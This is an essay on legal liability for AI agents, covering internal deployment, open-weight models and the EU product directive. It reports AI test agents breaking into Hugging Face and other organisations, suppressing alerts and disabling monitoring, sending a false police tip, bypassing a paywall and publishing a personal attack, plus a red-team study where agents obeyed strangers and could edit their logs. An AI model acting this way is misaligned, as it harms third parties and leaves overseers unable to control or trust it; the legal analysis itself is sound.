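Weil wants punitive damages to make the company pay before the disaster. In his example, an AI system can't recruit enough people for a drug trial honestly, so it deceives or coerces people into joining, and some fall ill. The victims' medical bills may be modest, but the incident shows that the developer released a system that would harm people to reach its goal. Weil would add damages for the larger harm that the same flaw could have caused, even if nobody at the company had been reckless.

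Suppose a model has a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing $1 trillion of harm, and its developer could pay at most $50bn. The expected harm is $1bn, but the developer's expected payment is only $50m, which leaves $950m uncovered. If the same flaw is likely to cause 100 smaller accidents that reach court, adding $9.5m to each award would make the developer pay the remaining $950m and give it a reason to fix the flaw early.

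This works only if smaller accidents come first and resemble the larger one. There might be no such accidents before a model helps someone make a biological weapon. Courts would also have to estimate the chance of a disaster that has never happened. The Supreme Court has also said that punitive damages should rarely reach ten times the compensation, so a victim with a $200,000 injury could seldom receive more than about $1.8m in punitive damages, far below the $9.5m the example requires. States can't repeal this limit because it is constitutional.

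Punitive damages for small accidents could also make the testing problem worse. If each reported incident might cost an extra $9.5m, a company has much more reason to hide incidents or avoid looking for them. Weil's proposal would work better alongside a duty to report incidents and independent checks on whether companies comply.

Even then, a large bill might come too late to make a company careful. Ramakrishnan warns that a developer already facing damages it can't pay may "gamble for resurrection" by releasing something riskier to try to earn enough to survive. If the gamble fails, the company loses little more than it would have anyway, and no money is left to compensate the new victims.

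## Systems used only inside the company

A company that considers an AI agent too risky to sell can still use it for its own research, programming and tests. Product liability may encourage this, because it applies to businesses that sell or distribute a product, not to a company that keeps a model to itself. On this argument, letting an agent act alone is legally safest inside the company that built it, so lawsuits over released products would shift risk to internal use, which outsiders know least about.

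### How far the law exempts internal use

Product liability in the United States generally requires a sale or other distribution, which can include free samples and promotional trials. Under the EU's revised directive, a company can also be liable for a product it "puts into service", which means using it commercially without having sold it first. A developer that runs an unreleased agent in its European offices might therefore face strict liability for an injury. It is less clear whether a laboratory test counts as commercial use.

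An unreleased model can also cause harm through the products a company sells. LaCasse reports in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability* that Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the AI Futures Project, told a Senate hearing in September 2026 that leading AI companies rely on code written almost completely by AI. If an internal agent puts a bug into a medicine app and the bug injures a patient, the company has sold her a defective app, even though it never sold the agent.

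The argument's larger weakness is that negligence doesn't require a sale. Ramakrishnan names stored model weights, private access and internal deployment among the situations that product liability may not cover. Suppose thieves copy a model's weights from a developer's poorly protected server and use the model to shut down a hospital. The developer distributed nothing, but an injured patient could argue that it should have foreseen the theft and guarded the weights better. Or suppose a developer gives a few outside testers a version without safety filters, and one of them uses it to hurt someone. A court might not treat that as commercial distribution, but a person can be negligent in trusting someone with something dangerous, such as lending a car to a drunk friend.

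Internal deployment is the simplest of the three, because the company itself decides what the agent may do. The Uber test car that killed Elaine Herzberg in 2018 was an internal system, since Uber hadn't sold it to anyone. Uber still settled with her family within two weeks.

A developer can pay more for a bodily injury if it was using the agent itself than if it had sold the agent to a customer. Suppose an agent's mistake injures a stranger and does $1m of harm. If a hospital had bought the agent and a nurse had approved the mistake, a jury might put 70% of the fault on the hospital, and the developer would pay $300,000. If the developer had been using the agent itself, it would have no customer to share the fault and would pay the full $1m.

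Internal use is legally safer mainly when the victim loses only money or data, since a stranger has no contract to rely on.

The argument also assumes that companies use agents more internally because they sell less. If a developer would have run the agent on its own research anyway, withholding it from customers removes one source of harm and leaves the other unchanged. But if computing power is limited, withdrawing agents from customers could free computers for internal use. Suppose a developer runs 10,000 agents for customers, each causing $1,000 of expected harm a year. If it withdraws them and leaves the computers idle, expected harm falls by $10m a year. If it instead uses the computers to run 10,000 research agents with fewer approval steps, each causing $1,500 of expected harm a year, the total rises by $5m.

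### The incidents of 2026

The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were part of an internal OpenAI test. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a nonprofit that later sued OpenAI, says about 700 agents took part in the break-in on 10 and 11 July, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026). The agents obtained confidential information, including credentials for Hugging Face's live systems. Because OpenAI was measuring hacking ability, it ran the test without the filters meant to stop its released models from attempting dangerous hacking. An internal version of a model can therefore be more dangerous than the version customers get.

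OpenAI says it did not learn of the attack until days later, when Hugging Face told it (Stanciuc, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents*). OpenAI announced the incident on 21 July.

Other incidents came to light over the following months. California's complaint says OpenAI told the state's attorney general that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times in testing. The complaint lists earlier cases involving the Wikimedia Foundation and RubyGems, a library of shared software, and says agents took data from Australian government websites. OpenAI also warned dozens of other organisations that its agents had entered their systems. The state says some of those agents reached employees' names, birth dates and addresses.

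Anthropic also made disclosures. Stanciuc reports that its models sent a false tip to the police during testing. In its complaint, Irreplaceable Education Fund identifies the recipient as the Philadelphia Police Department and cites news reports that the tip concerned an unsolved murder. The Fund also alleges that an AI agent bypassed a paywall to reach Georgia's vote-count data. The report it cites identifies the agent as Anthropic's Claude.

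None of these incidents is known to have injured anyone. They cost the victims time, privacy and the price of an investigation.

They also show how much outsiders depend on the developer for information. A customer finds out when a shopping agent buys the wrong tickets, but when an internal agent enters a stranger's server, the best evidence may be in the developer's own logs, which may be incomplete. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) notes that in early October OpenAI reported that agents it used internally had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring.

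None of the lawsuits so far would compensate the victims. LASST sued on 29 September and asked for an order against further unauthorised access but not for damages. The four nonprofits that sued in November want to halt new models, and California mainly wants an injunction, penalties and OpenAI's profits from the practices. Hugging Face itself doesn't appear to have sued. LASST's founder, Tyler Whitmer, called it the "obvious potential plaintiff" and said it hadn't sued for "structural reasons". One may be that its business depends on AI developers using its site.

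### Who pays in Case C

The hacked company in Case C wants to recover the cost of its investigation. Its chances depend on which claim it brings.

| Claim | Covers the cost of an investigation? | Main obstacle | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product liability | No | No sale, and no physical damage | Fails |
| Negligence | Usually not | The victim lost only money | Probably fails |
| Federal computer-crime statute | Yes | Nobody at the developer intended the break-in | Probably fails |
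| California computer-crime statute | Yes | Proving what the developer knew | Uncertain |

Carelessness may be the easiest part to prove. California calls the Hugging Face attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). LASST alleges that OpenAI took a compromised part of its test system offline on 5 July and resumed the tests two days later, before the attack. But even obvious carelessness doesn't overcome the rule against recovering purely financial losses. In 2019 California's highest court applied that rule to businesses that lost income after a huge gas leak near Los Angeles, even though the harm to local trade was easy to foresee.

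The federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act fits the victim's loss much better. It allows a suit over unauthorised access if the victim's losses reach $5,000 within a year, including the cost of responding to the intrusion and assessing the damage. However, someone must have accessed the computer intentionally, and OpenAI's staff wanted the agents to solve hacking problems inside a closed environment, not to attack another company.

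A plaintiff could try to use the agents' own reasoning as evidence of the company's intent. LASST's complaint cites a report by the evaluator METR, which found that some agents described their conduct as "out of scope and unethical". If employees had written that, a court might attribute their intent to the company. But software isn't a legal person, and courts would have to extend the law considerably to treat a model's reasoning as its developer's state of mind.

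If a developer repeats a test knowing that a break-in is practically certain, a court could infer that it intended one. Eighty earlier incidents don't necessarily show such certainty. If they happened in 100,000 tests, the chance of an incident in any one test was less than one in 1,000. Running the test again may be reckless, but a break-in is far from certain.

California's statute is more promising because it covers anyone who knowingly and without permission accesses a computer or causes someone else to access it. The owner can recover the reasonable cost of checking whether the intruder altered anything, which is the loss in Case C. Under AB 316, OpenAI can't defend itself by arguing that its agents acted autonomously. But the victim must still prove that OpenAI acted knowingly, and the outcome may depend on what its staff understood when they restarted the tests on 7 July. A court could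 find that they knew the agents were misbehaving but not that they would enter Hugging Face's servers.

LASST relies on this statute, but it faces a further difficulty because it wasn't the victim. It argues that its staff spent dozens of hours briefing regulators and the public about the incident instead of doing other work. The order it seeks would forbid OpenAI from "knowingly" accessing other people's computers, so the same dispute about knowledge could arise after another break-in.

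Case C would end differently if someone got hurt. For example, if the agent had disabled a hospital's computers and a patient had died, the patient's family could sue for negligence without proving that anyone intended the attack. Companies therefore have a much stronger legal reason to keep internal agents away from hospitals and power stations than from ordinary businesses' files.

### Why companies keep strong models to themselves

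Developers that have withheld models have mostly cited misuse rather than liability. In February 2019 OpenAI held back the full version of GPT-2, an early language model, because it feared malicious use. It released the model that November, after finding no strong evidence of misuse. Liability law hadn't changed in those nine months, so it can't explain the reversal.

In April 2026 Anthropic gave only selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, so that they could repair their software before attackers had similar tools. Ramakrishnan quotes Anthropic's statement that the model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Fear of lawsuits could also have led to this decision, because a company can limit its liability through contracts with a few large customers but has no contract with the public. But if a criminal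 had used a released version to rob a bank's customers, Anthropic could have argued that it wasn't responsible for his crime and that the victims had lost only money. Concern about misuse explains the decision better, because Anthropic's expected legal costs were probably small compared with the harm.

Cost and competition can also lead companies to limit access to a system. Sam Altman cited the computing power that Dots needed as one reason for launching them to a small group. A model that speeds up research may be worth more to its developer if rivals can't use it or train on its answers. In 2024, OpenAI cited competitive advantage as one reason for hiding the detailed reasoning of its o1 model from users. Companies have less reason to admit to this motive than to concern about misuse. But competition also encourages release, because a model used only internally earns no subscription revenue.

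Liability could still keep a model inside the company for longer, because a developer that fears lawsuits may extend testing before release. The test versions may also have fewer safeguards. Suppose three extra months of testing cause two break-ins a month but prevent 100 injuries among customers. The delay is probably worthwhile, but the six victims of the break-ins may have no legal claim. Better containment would reduce the number of break-ins without shortening the tests.

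### The Hawley–Murphy bill

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, have introduced a bill that would make developers and operators of AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*). The AI Agent Accountability Act would amend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and set separate tests for the two groups (葉, 2026, *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*). An operator would be liable if it knew that its agent would recklessly cause damage or loss by hacking. A developer would be liable if it failed to take reasonable precautions when it knew, or should have known, that its agent could hack. The US and state attorneys general could enforce the rules.

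The developer's test doesn't depend on a sale, so it would remove much of the legal difference between internal and released systems, at least for hacking. OpenAI could hardly deny knowing that its agents could hack, because it was testing them for that ability. The dispute would be over whether its containment was reasonable. If the statute's existing right to sue applied to the new offence, the victim in Case C could probably recover the cost of its investigation.

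The bill would not cover internal incidents other than hacking, such as a false tip to the police, or libel or fraud by an unreleased agent. The bill would also make developers liable for carelessness through a criminal statute, and Murphy has suggested that executives could go to prison. That could make companies much more careful about containment, but it could also make them reluctant to warn other organisations about break-ins, since prosecutors might use any warning as evidence. The words "should have known" would at least prevent a developer from escaping liability by never testing whether its agents can hack.

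Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) reports that two of Hawley's fellow Republicans, Rick Scott and Joni Ernst, raised a different objection at the hearing, stressing the need to keep up with China. A duty to contain tests would slow research somewhat, but it wouldn't stop a company from building a stronger model, so this objection applies better to limits on development than to Hawley's bill.

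### Liability despite reasonable care

Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of her CLAIM Act in October. The draft would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers, according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026). Stanciuc reports that developers would be responsible for harm even if they had taken reasonable care.

Strict liability would address Shavell's problem of too much activity, which the Hawley–Murphy bill does not solve. Suppose a developer spends $20m on the best available containment, and its agents still have a 5% chance each year of doing $100m of damage. The developer would pay for that remaining $5m of expected harm only under strict liability, so only then would it have a reason to drop tests that are worth less to it than the risk they create. Hawthorne similarly asks, in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*,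 whether negligence is adequate if reasonable care can't eliminate the risk to outsiders.

The effect on internal systems depends on which agents such a law covers. If it covers every agent a developer runs, the company gains nothing by keeping an agent internal. If it covers only agents that customers use, internal use becomes more attractive. Suppose releasing an agent would earn $30m and cause $35m of harm, while using the same computers for research would earn $10m and cause $15m. The company would choose research under a strict rule that covered only released agents, because it would keep the $10m and outsiders would bear the $15m loss. If the rule covered both uses, the company would do neither.

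A strict liability rule would help in Case C only if it also covered financial losses. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, proposed a narrower rule at the Senate hearing. LaCasse reports that Ohm would hold developers and deployers strictly liable when an AI-related cyber incident causes serious physical injury or death. For other losses, Ohm suggested that Congress amend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act so that consumers could sue over attacks by AI agents. Victims can already sue under that statute, so the amendment would help most if it also relaxed the intent requirement.

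The main objection to strict liability is that it could discourage tests that make released products safer. A developer that pays for every escape during a hacking test, but seldom pays when a customer's agent hacks someone, might test less. Strict liability also can't make a developer pay more than it has, and insurance might not cover the rest. Irreplaceable Education Fund's complaint cites an amended stock-market filing in which Anthropic warns that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

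### What OpenAI and Anthropic propose

After the break-ins, Altman argued publicly that the world should accept some bad outcomes in return for AI's benefits, according to Reuters' *「AIの多少の悪影響は許容すべき」 OpenAIアルトマン氏、“AIが暴走”してなおAnthropicと主張がズレる訳* (2026). That would be easier to accept if the people who benefited also bore the losses. Hugging Face's customers and the employees whose records the agents reached had no say in the tests.

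OpenAI supports some regulation of internal systems. In August it endorsed California's AI safety law, which requires companies to report when they lose control of a model, and asked the state to extend the law to cover the monitoring of models still in development. The extension would address internal risk more directly than product liability does, and it would apply before anyone was harmed. But it wouldn't compensate victims, and its effectiveness would depend on the monitoring, which OpenAI's own agents have sometimes disabled.

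Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants a regulator modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration. Reuters reports that the regulator could require tests and audits, and block or withdraw models that failed public safety standards. The power to block a release wouldn't have protected Hugging Face, because the agents were still in testing. To cover internal systems, the regulator would need to inspect companies' containment measures before the most dangerous tests begin. Kim van Sparrentak's proposal for a European law covering testing and development would face the same problem, since an inspector who arrives shortly before release may be months too late.

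## Openly released models and developers who cannot be made to pay

Liability could also push users from careful developers to developers who cannot be made to pay. If OpenAI makes its agent ask before every payment because it fears lawsuits, a user who dislikes the questions can download an open-weight model and run an agent that never asks. The developer that released the model may be abroad, have no money or have a good defence, so perhaps nobody pays for the harm the agent causes.

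How much harm this does depends on how many people switch and who they are. Suppose hosted agents, which run on the developer's computers, cause $60 of expected harm per user a year, and new approval steps cut that to $20. Suppose also that an unrestricted agent built on an open-weight model causes $100 per user. Total harm still falls if fewer than half of users switch. But if the people who switch are mostly those with dangerous plans, and each causes $500 of harm, the benefit disappears once one in twelve users switches.

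### Who could be liable along the chain

An open-weight model may pass through several hands before it harms anyone.

| Party | Possible claim in the United States | Under the EU's product liability directive | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original developer | Negligence, and product liability if the release was commercial | Liable if it supplied the model commercially | Proving that its model was involved |
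| Person who modifies the model | Negligence | Liable as a manufacturer after a substantial change, if the new supply is commercial | Often anonymous or unable to pay |
| Website that stores the files | Negligence, if courts recognise a duty | Rarely liable | It neither built nor ran the model |
| Business that sells an agent built on the model | Negligence and product liability | Liable as the manufacturer | May be too small to pay |
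| User who runs the agent | Negligence | Usually outside the directive | Unable to pay for a large loss |

The original developer has several defences. Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2026), in *Untangling AI Openness*, list the rule against recovering purely financial losses, licences that supply the model "as is", and the argument that somebody else's misuse caused the harm. A developer can also argue that nobody can build permanent safeguards into a model that others are free to change. Nobel et al. conclude that releasing a dangerous model openly "may carry the least legal risk", although it is the only kind of release that nobody can undo.

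Some of these defences are weaker than they look. A licence, like any contract, doesn't bind people who never agreed to it. Ramakrishnan notes that researchers have not yet succeeded in making safeguards that survive modification. A developer that knows its safeguards will be removed would struggle to argue that the removal was unforeseeable, so a court could treat the release itself as careless.

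The person who removes a model's safeguards is often the most blameworthy and the hardest to find. Anyone with the weights and modest technical skill can remove the safeguards by fine-tuning, or training the model further on chosen examples. Nobel and colleagues suggest that courts could instead hold platforms that host the weights liable when misuse was foreseeable and the platform could have prevented it, though they worry that this would discourage an essential service. In the United States, hosts would probably also invoke the federal law that protects websites from many claims over what other people post, but it is unclear whether that law covers model weights.

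Users are easier to blame. *Acting with AI* describes an agent that published a personal attack on a software maintainer in February 2026 after its code contribution was rejected. Its operator had reportedly given it broad freedom to post and had not read the attack before the agent published it. In California, AB 316 would prevent him from arguing in his defense that the agent acted autonomously. But if a private user's agent broke into a company, as in Case C, and the investigation cost $200,000, the user probably couldn't pay.

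### The EU's exemption for open-source software

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) doesn't apply to free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. A volunteer or nonprofit that posts a model on a public repository is therefore normally exempt. Developers lose the exemption if they charge for the software, or if they require personal data and use it for anything other than improving the software's security, compatibility or ability to work with other software.

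A large company that gives away a model to help the rest of its business is harder to classify, because free supply can be commercial under the directive. The European Commission says that the Cyber Resilience Act, an EU law on the security of digital products, also covers open-source software only if it is supplied as part of a commercial activity. According to Open Source For You's *EU Clarifies CRA Rules For Non Commercial Open Source*, the Commission's guidance counts paid enterprise editions and services that make money through the software as commercial. Guidance on that act doesn't bind courts interpreting the directive, but if they read it the same way, a developer that publishes a model's weights and also sells a hosted version might lose the exemption.

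An open-weight model may not be open-source software. According to Interoperable Europe, a Commission website, the AI Act's definition of open source mentions public weights, while the directive's mentions openly shared source code. A developer can publish a model's weights but keep its training code and data secret, and some licences restrict use. Meta's licence for its Llama models, for example, requires companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask for permission. Most cases will depend on whether the release was commercial, rather than on this classification, because the directive covers only products that someone supplies or uses commercially, whatever the licence.

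The exemption doesn't cover a company that builds a product on the model. If a start-up sells a health agent that runs on a volunteer's model, and a defect in the model leads to the wrong dose in Case B, the start-up is liable and the volunteer is not. The patient keeps her strict liability claim as long as the start-up can pay. If it can't, she depends on national compensation schemes, which the directive allows but doesn't require. If she downloaded the volunteer's model and set up the agent herself, she has no claim under the directive.

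### When a free release is commercial in the United States

American product liability law raises a similar question, whether a free release counts as commercial distribution. Ramakrishnan imagines a teenager who downloads a free model that induces him to harm himself, because its developer never tested it properly. If the developer released the model for a business advantage, the release is arguably commercial distribution, and product liability applies. Without such a motive, product liability almost certainly doesn't apply. The American Law Institute's summary of product liability law supports this distinction by treating a business as a distributor if it provides products to promote either their use or some other commercial activity.

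A company can profit from a free model by selling something people need alongside it. For example, a company that rents out computers has a good reason to give away a model that takes $10,000 of computing a year to run. Nobel and colleagues describe Meta's release of Llama as a self-interested business decision, made partly to crowd out competitors' closed systems. On that description, the release looks much more like commercial distribution than a university laboratory's release of a model does.

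Courts could extend product liability to every free release, but Ramakrishnan warns that a hobbyist who puts the model into a free app could then owe damages too, since everyone who distributes a defective product can be liable. Courts could make an exception for the hobbyist, but they hold distributors liable partly because the victim may have no one else to sue. That may be the case here when the developer is abroad or bankrupt.

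A negligence claim doesn't require a sale. *Open Source AI, Open Liability AI* (Choi, 2026) disputes the assumption that the "open source" label brings immunity. It traces that assumption to charitable immunity, a discredited doctrine that protected charities from lawsuits, and argues that generosity and public benefit don't remove the duty to take care. *Tainted Source Code* (Choi, 2025) compares donated code with donated food and blood. Judges gave charitable donors no special protection, and legislatures later added limited safe harbours. Federal law, for example, protects people who donate food in good faith unless they are grossly negligent.

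A similar rule could suit free models. It might protect a volunteer who published the problems he knew about, but not a company that knew its model encouraged self-harm. It would also partly answer Nobel and colleagues' worry that broad liability would leave the field to large companies, because small teams can't afford even a lawsuit they would win. But Choi's argument removes only the defence of generosity, so the victim must still prove that the developer's model caused her loss and that tort law covers it.

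### A missing log can protect the developer

Proving causation is harder when the attacker downloaded the model. The developer of a hosted model may have logs showing what he asked for and received, but if he ran his own copy, any record is on his computer. Ramakrishnan points out that this difficulty gives developers a perverse reason to choose open release, the riskier form. The figures below are invented and exclude revenue.

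| | Hosted model with monitoring | Downloadable model |
|---|---|---|
| Expected harm from misuse | $40m | $100m |
| Share of the harm that victims can trace to the model | 50% | 10% |
| Developer's expected payment under strict liability | $20m | $10m |
| Payment under negligence, if courts find only the open release careless | Nothing | $10m |

Under strict liability, the developer saves $10m by publishing the weights, even though expected harm rises by $60m. A negligence rule reverses the incentive in this example because the developer owes nothing if it hosts the model and takes reasonable care. Ramakrishnan counts this as a reason to prefer negligence. However, the incentive reverses only if courts find an open release careless. If they consider both hosting and open release reasonable, the developer pays nothing either way and will choose whichever is better for business.

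Courts could make causation easier to prove. In 1980 California's highest court let women sue several makers of a drug that their mothers had taken during pregnancy, even though the women couldn't identify whose pills had harmed them. Each company paid according to its market share. That solution fits AI models poorly because they differ from one another, whereas the pills were essentially identical. Dividing damages according to downloads would make a careful developer pay for harm caused by a careless developer's model. Under the EU's directive, courts presume that a product is defective if it lacks record-keeping that the law requires, but this doesn't help a victim who can't tell which product the attacker used.

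A downloaded model may still leave evidence. OpenClaw, an open-source program many people use to run their own agents, stores daily logs and other memory in files. But *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) found that an agent could edit these files. Its owner presumably could too. A user who runs her own agent therefore controls this evidence, and she is also the person most likely to owe damages.

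### Developers in other countries

Even a victim who can prove her case may be unable to collect from a foreign developer. An American court first needs authority over the developer. In 2011 the Supreme Court held that New Jersey's courts couldn't hear a worker's claim against the British maker of a machine that had injured his hand, because the company hadn't directed its business at New Jersey. A developer that posts weights for the whole world could make the same argument. Even if the victim wins, the developer may have no American assets, and if it is Chinese, courts in China rarely enforce American judgments.

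Courts have more power over foreign companies that want to keep doing business in their country. Taishan Gypsum, a Chinese manufacturer, ignored early American lawsuits over plasterboard that gave off corrosive gas. In 2014 a federal judge barred it from doing business in the United States until it took part in the case, and in 2019 it settled for $248m. Similar pressure might work on Alibaba, which develops the Qwen models and has shares trading in New York. It would be much less effective against a small laboratory that only gives its models' weights away.

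The EU's rule that a victim can sue the importer works well for physical goods but less well for downloads. If a German user downloads the weights directly from a Chinese developer's website, there may be no importer. In that case, the directive lets the victim sue a business that handles at least two of warehousing, packaging, addressing and dispatch, but a download needs none of these.

The seller of a finished agent is much easier to hold liable. A Berlin company that builds a medicine agent on a Chinese model is liable for defects in the model as well as in its own work, even if it can never recover the money from the model's developer. Many American states also let victims sue a seller when they can't get compensation from the manufacturer. Sellers therefore have good reason to test the model carefully or to buy one from a developer that could pay part of the damages.

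### The case for open release

Open release also has benefits, including for safety. Ramakrishnan accepts that interpretability research, which studies how a model works internally, generally requires access to the weights. Open release lets outside researchers do this work without the developer's permission. Nobel and colleagues add that people can adapt open models to local needs without paying to train one from scratch. For example, a team in Nairobi or São Paulo could build a tool for farmers. Ramaswamy and Perault (2026), in *Asserting American Leadership in Open Source AI*, make a commercial case for open tools, which are cheap and easy to modify. They write for Andreessen Horowitz, an investment firm whose start-ups would benefit.

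CDT, a digital-rights group in Washington, warned the US government that broad regulation of open models based on speculative risks could undermine democratic values (CDT, 2024). The risk of AI agents breaking into servers is no longer speculative, because agents have broken into Hugging Face. But those agents came from OpenAI, so the incident is a better argument for supervising internal tests than for restricting open models.

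Some of the benefits of open release don't require making the weights public. A company can give the weights to trusted researchers and offer everyone else a hosted version. Researchers could then study the model without criminals getting a copy. But the company would choose who examined it, and the team in Nairobi might get only the hosted version.

### Are users switching?

A user can run an agent without any AI company's involvement. *OpenClaw and Ollama in Agentic AI* (2026) ran OpenClaw entirely on local hardware with two small open-weight models, one from the Qwen family and one from Google. Larger models need more equipment. *ClawArena* (2026), which tests models in OpenClaw, used four professional graphics cards to run two open-weight models and reached another, Kimi K2.5, through Microsoft's Azure cloud. If a user reaches an open model through a cloud service like Azure, a large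 company could keep logs and cut off her access.

Users can switch models and keep the same agent. *ClawBench* (2026) used the same OpenClaw setup to test models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and two Chinese developers on 153 everyday online tasks. This was an experiment, so it shows that users could switch, but not how many do or why.

Users who want fewer approval steps may not need an open-weight model. Shapira and colleagues ran some OpenClaw agents on Kimi K2.5 and others on Anthropic's hosted Claude Opus, and gave them email accounts and unrestricted command-line access. Over two weeks, 20 researchers tried to make the agents misbehave. Some agents obeyed strangers, revealed sensitive information or ran destructive commands. The user had removed the limits by choosing different agent software, and could still use a leading model. Even without those limits, the agents usually asked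 their owners for detailed instructions instead of acting alone.

People have other reasons to run open-weight models, and these would remain if hosted developers faced no liability.

- **Cost:** Users pay no fee for each request, although they need suitable hardware.
- **Privacy:** *Security, Privacy, and Ethical Risks in OpenClaw* (2026) finds that self-hosting can ease worries about how an AI company handles data. But it also concentrates access on the user's own machine and exposes her to unsafe plugins.
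- **Control:** Users can modify the model and keep a version that its developer would have withdrawn.

Liability could add to the first reason by raising the price of hosted agents. The health agent in the earlier example caused $4 of expected harm per order. If its developer passed all of that on to users, someone who placed ten orders a year would pay $40 more. That is a weak reason to set up and maintain an agent at home, particularly since the best open-weight models are some months behind the best hosted ones. But a lag of only months limits what developers can achieve by restricting hosted agents, because users may soon be able to download a model that does what the hosted one was not allowed to do.

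Attackers have stronger reasons to avoid supervision, but they use hosted models too. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude Code against about 30 organisations. Anthropic noticed the attacks, banned the accounts and warned the victims, which the developer of a downloaded model couldn't have done. If such groups move to open-weight models, liability will be only a small part of the reason, because Anthropic would want to keep spies off its service even if no victim could sue.

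Liability therefore probably explains only a small part of any shift to open-weight models among private users, and less among criminals. It may discourage businesses from switching. A pharmacy that replaces a hosted agent with one it builds on a free model takes on the developer's responsibilities as well as its own. If a patient receives the wrong dose, the pharmacy can no longer point to OpenAI as another company she could sue.
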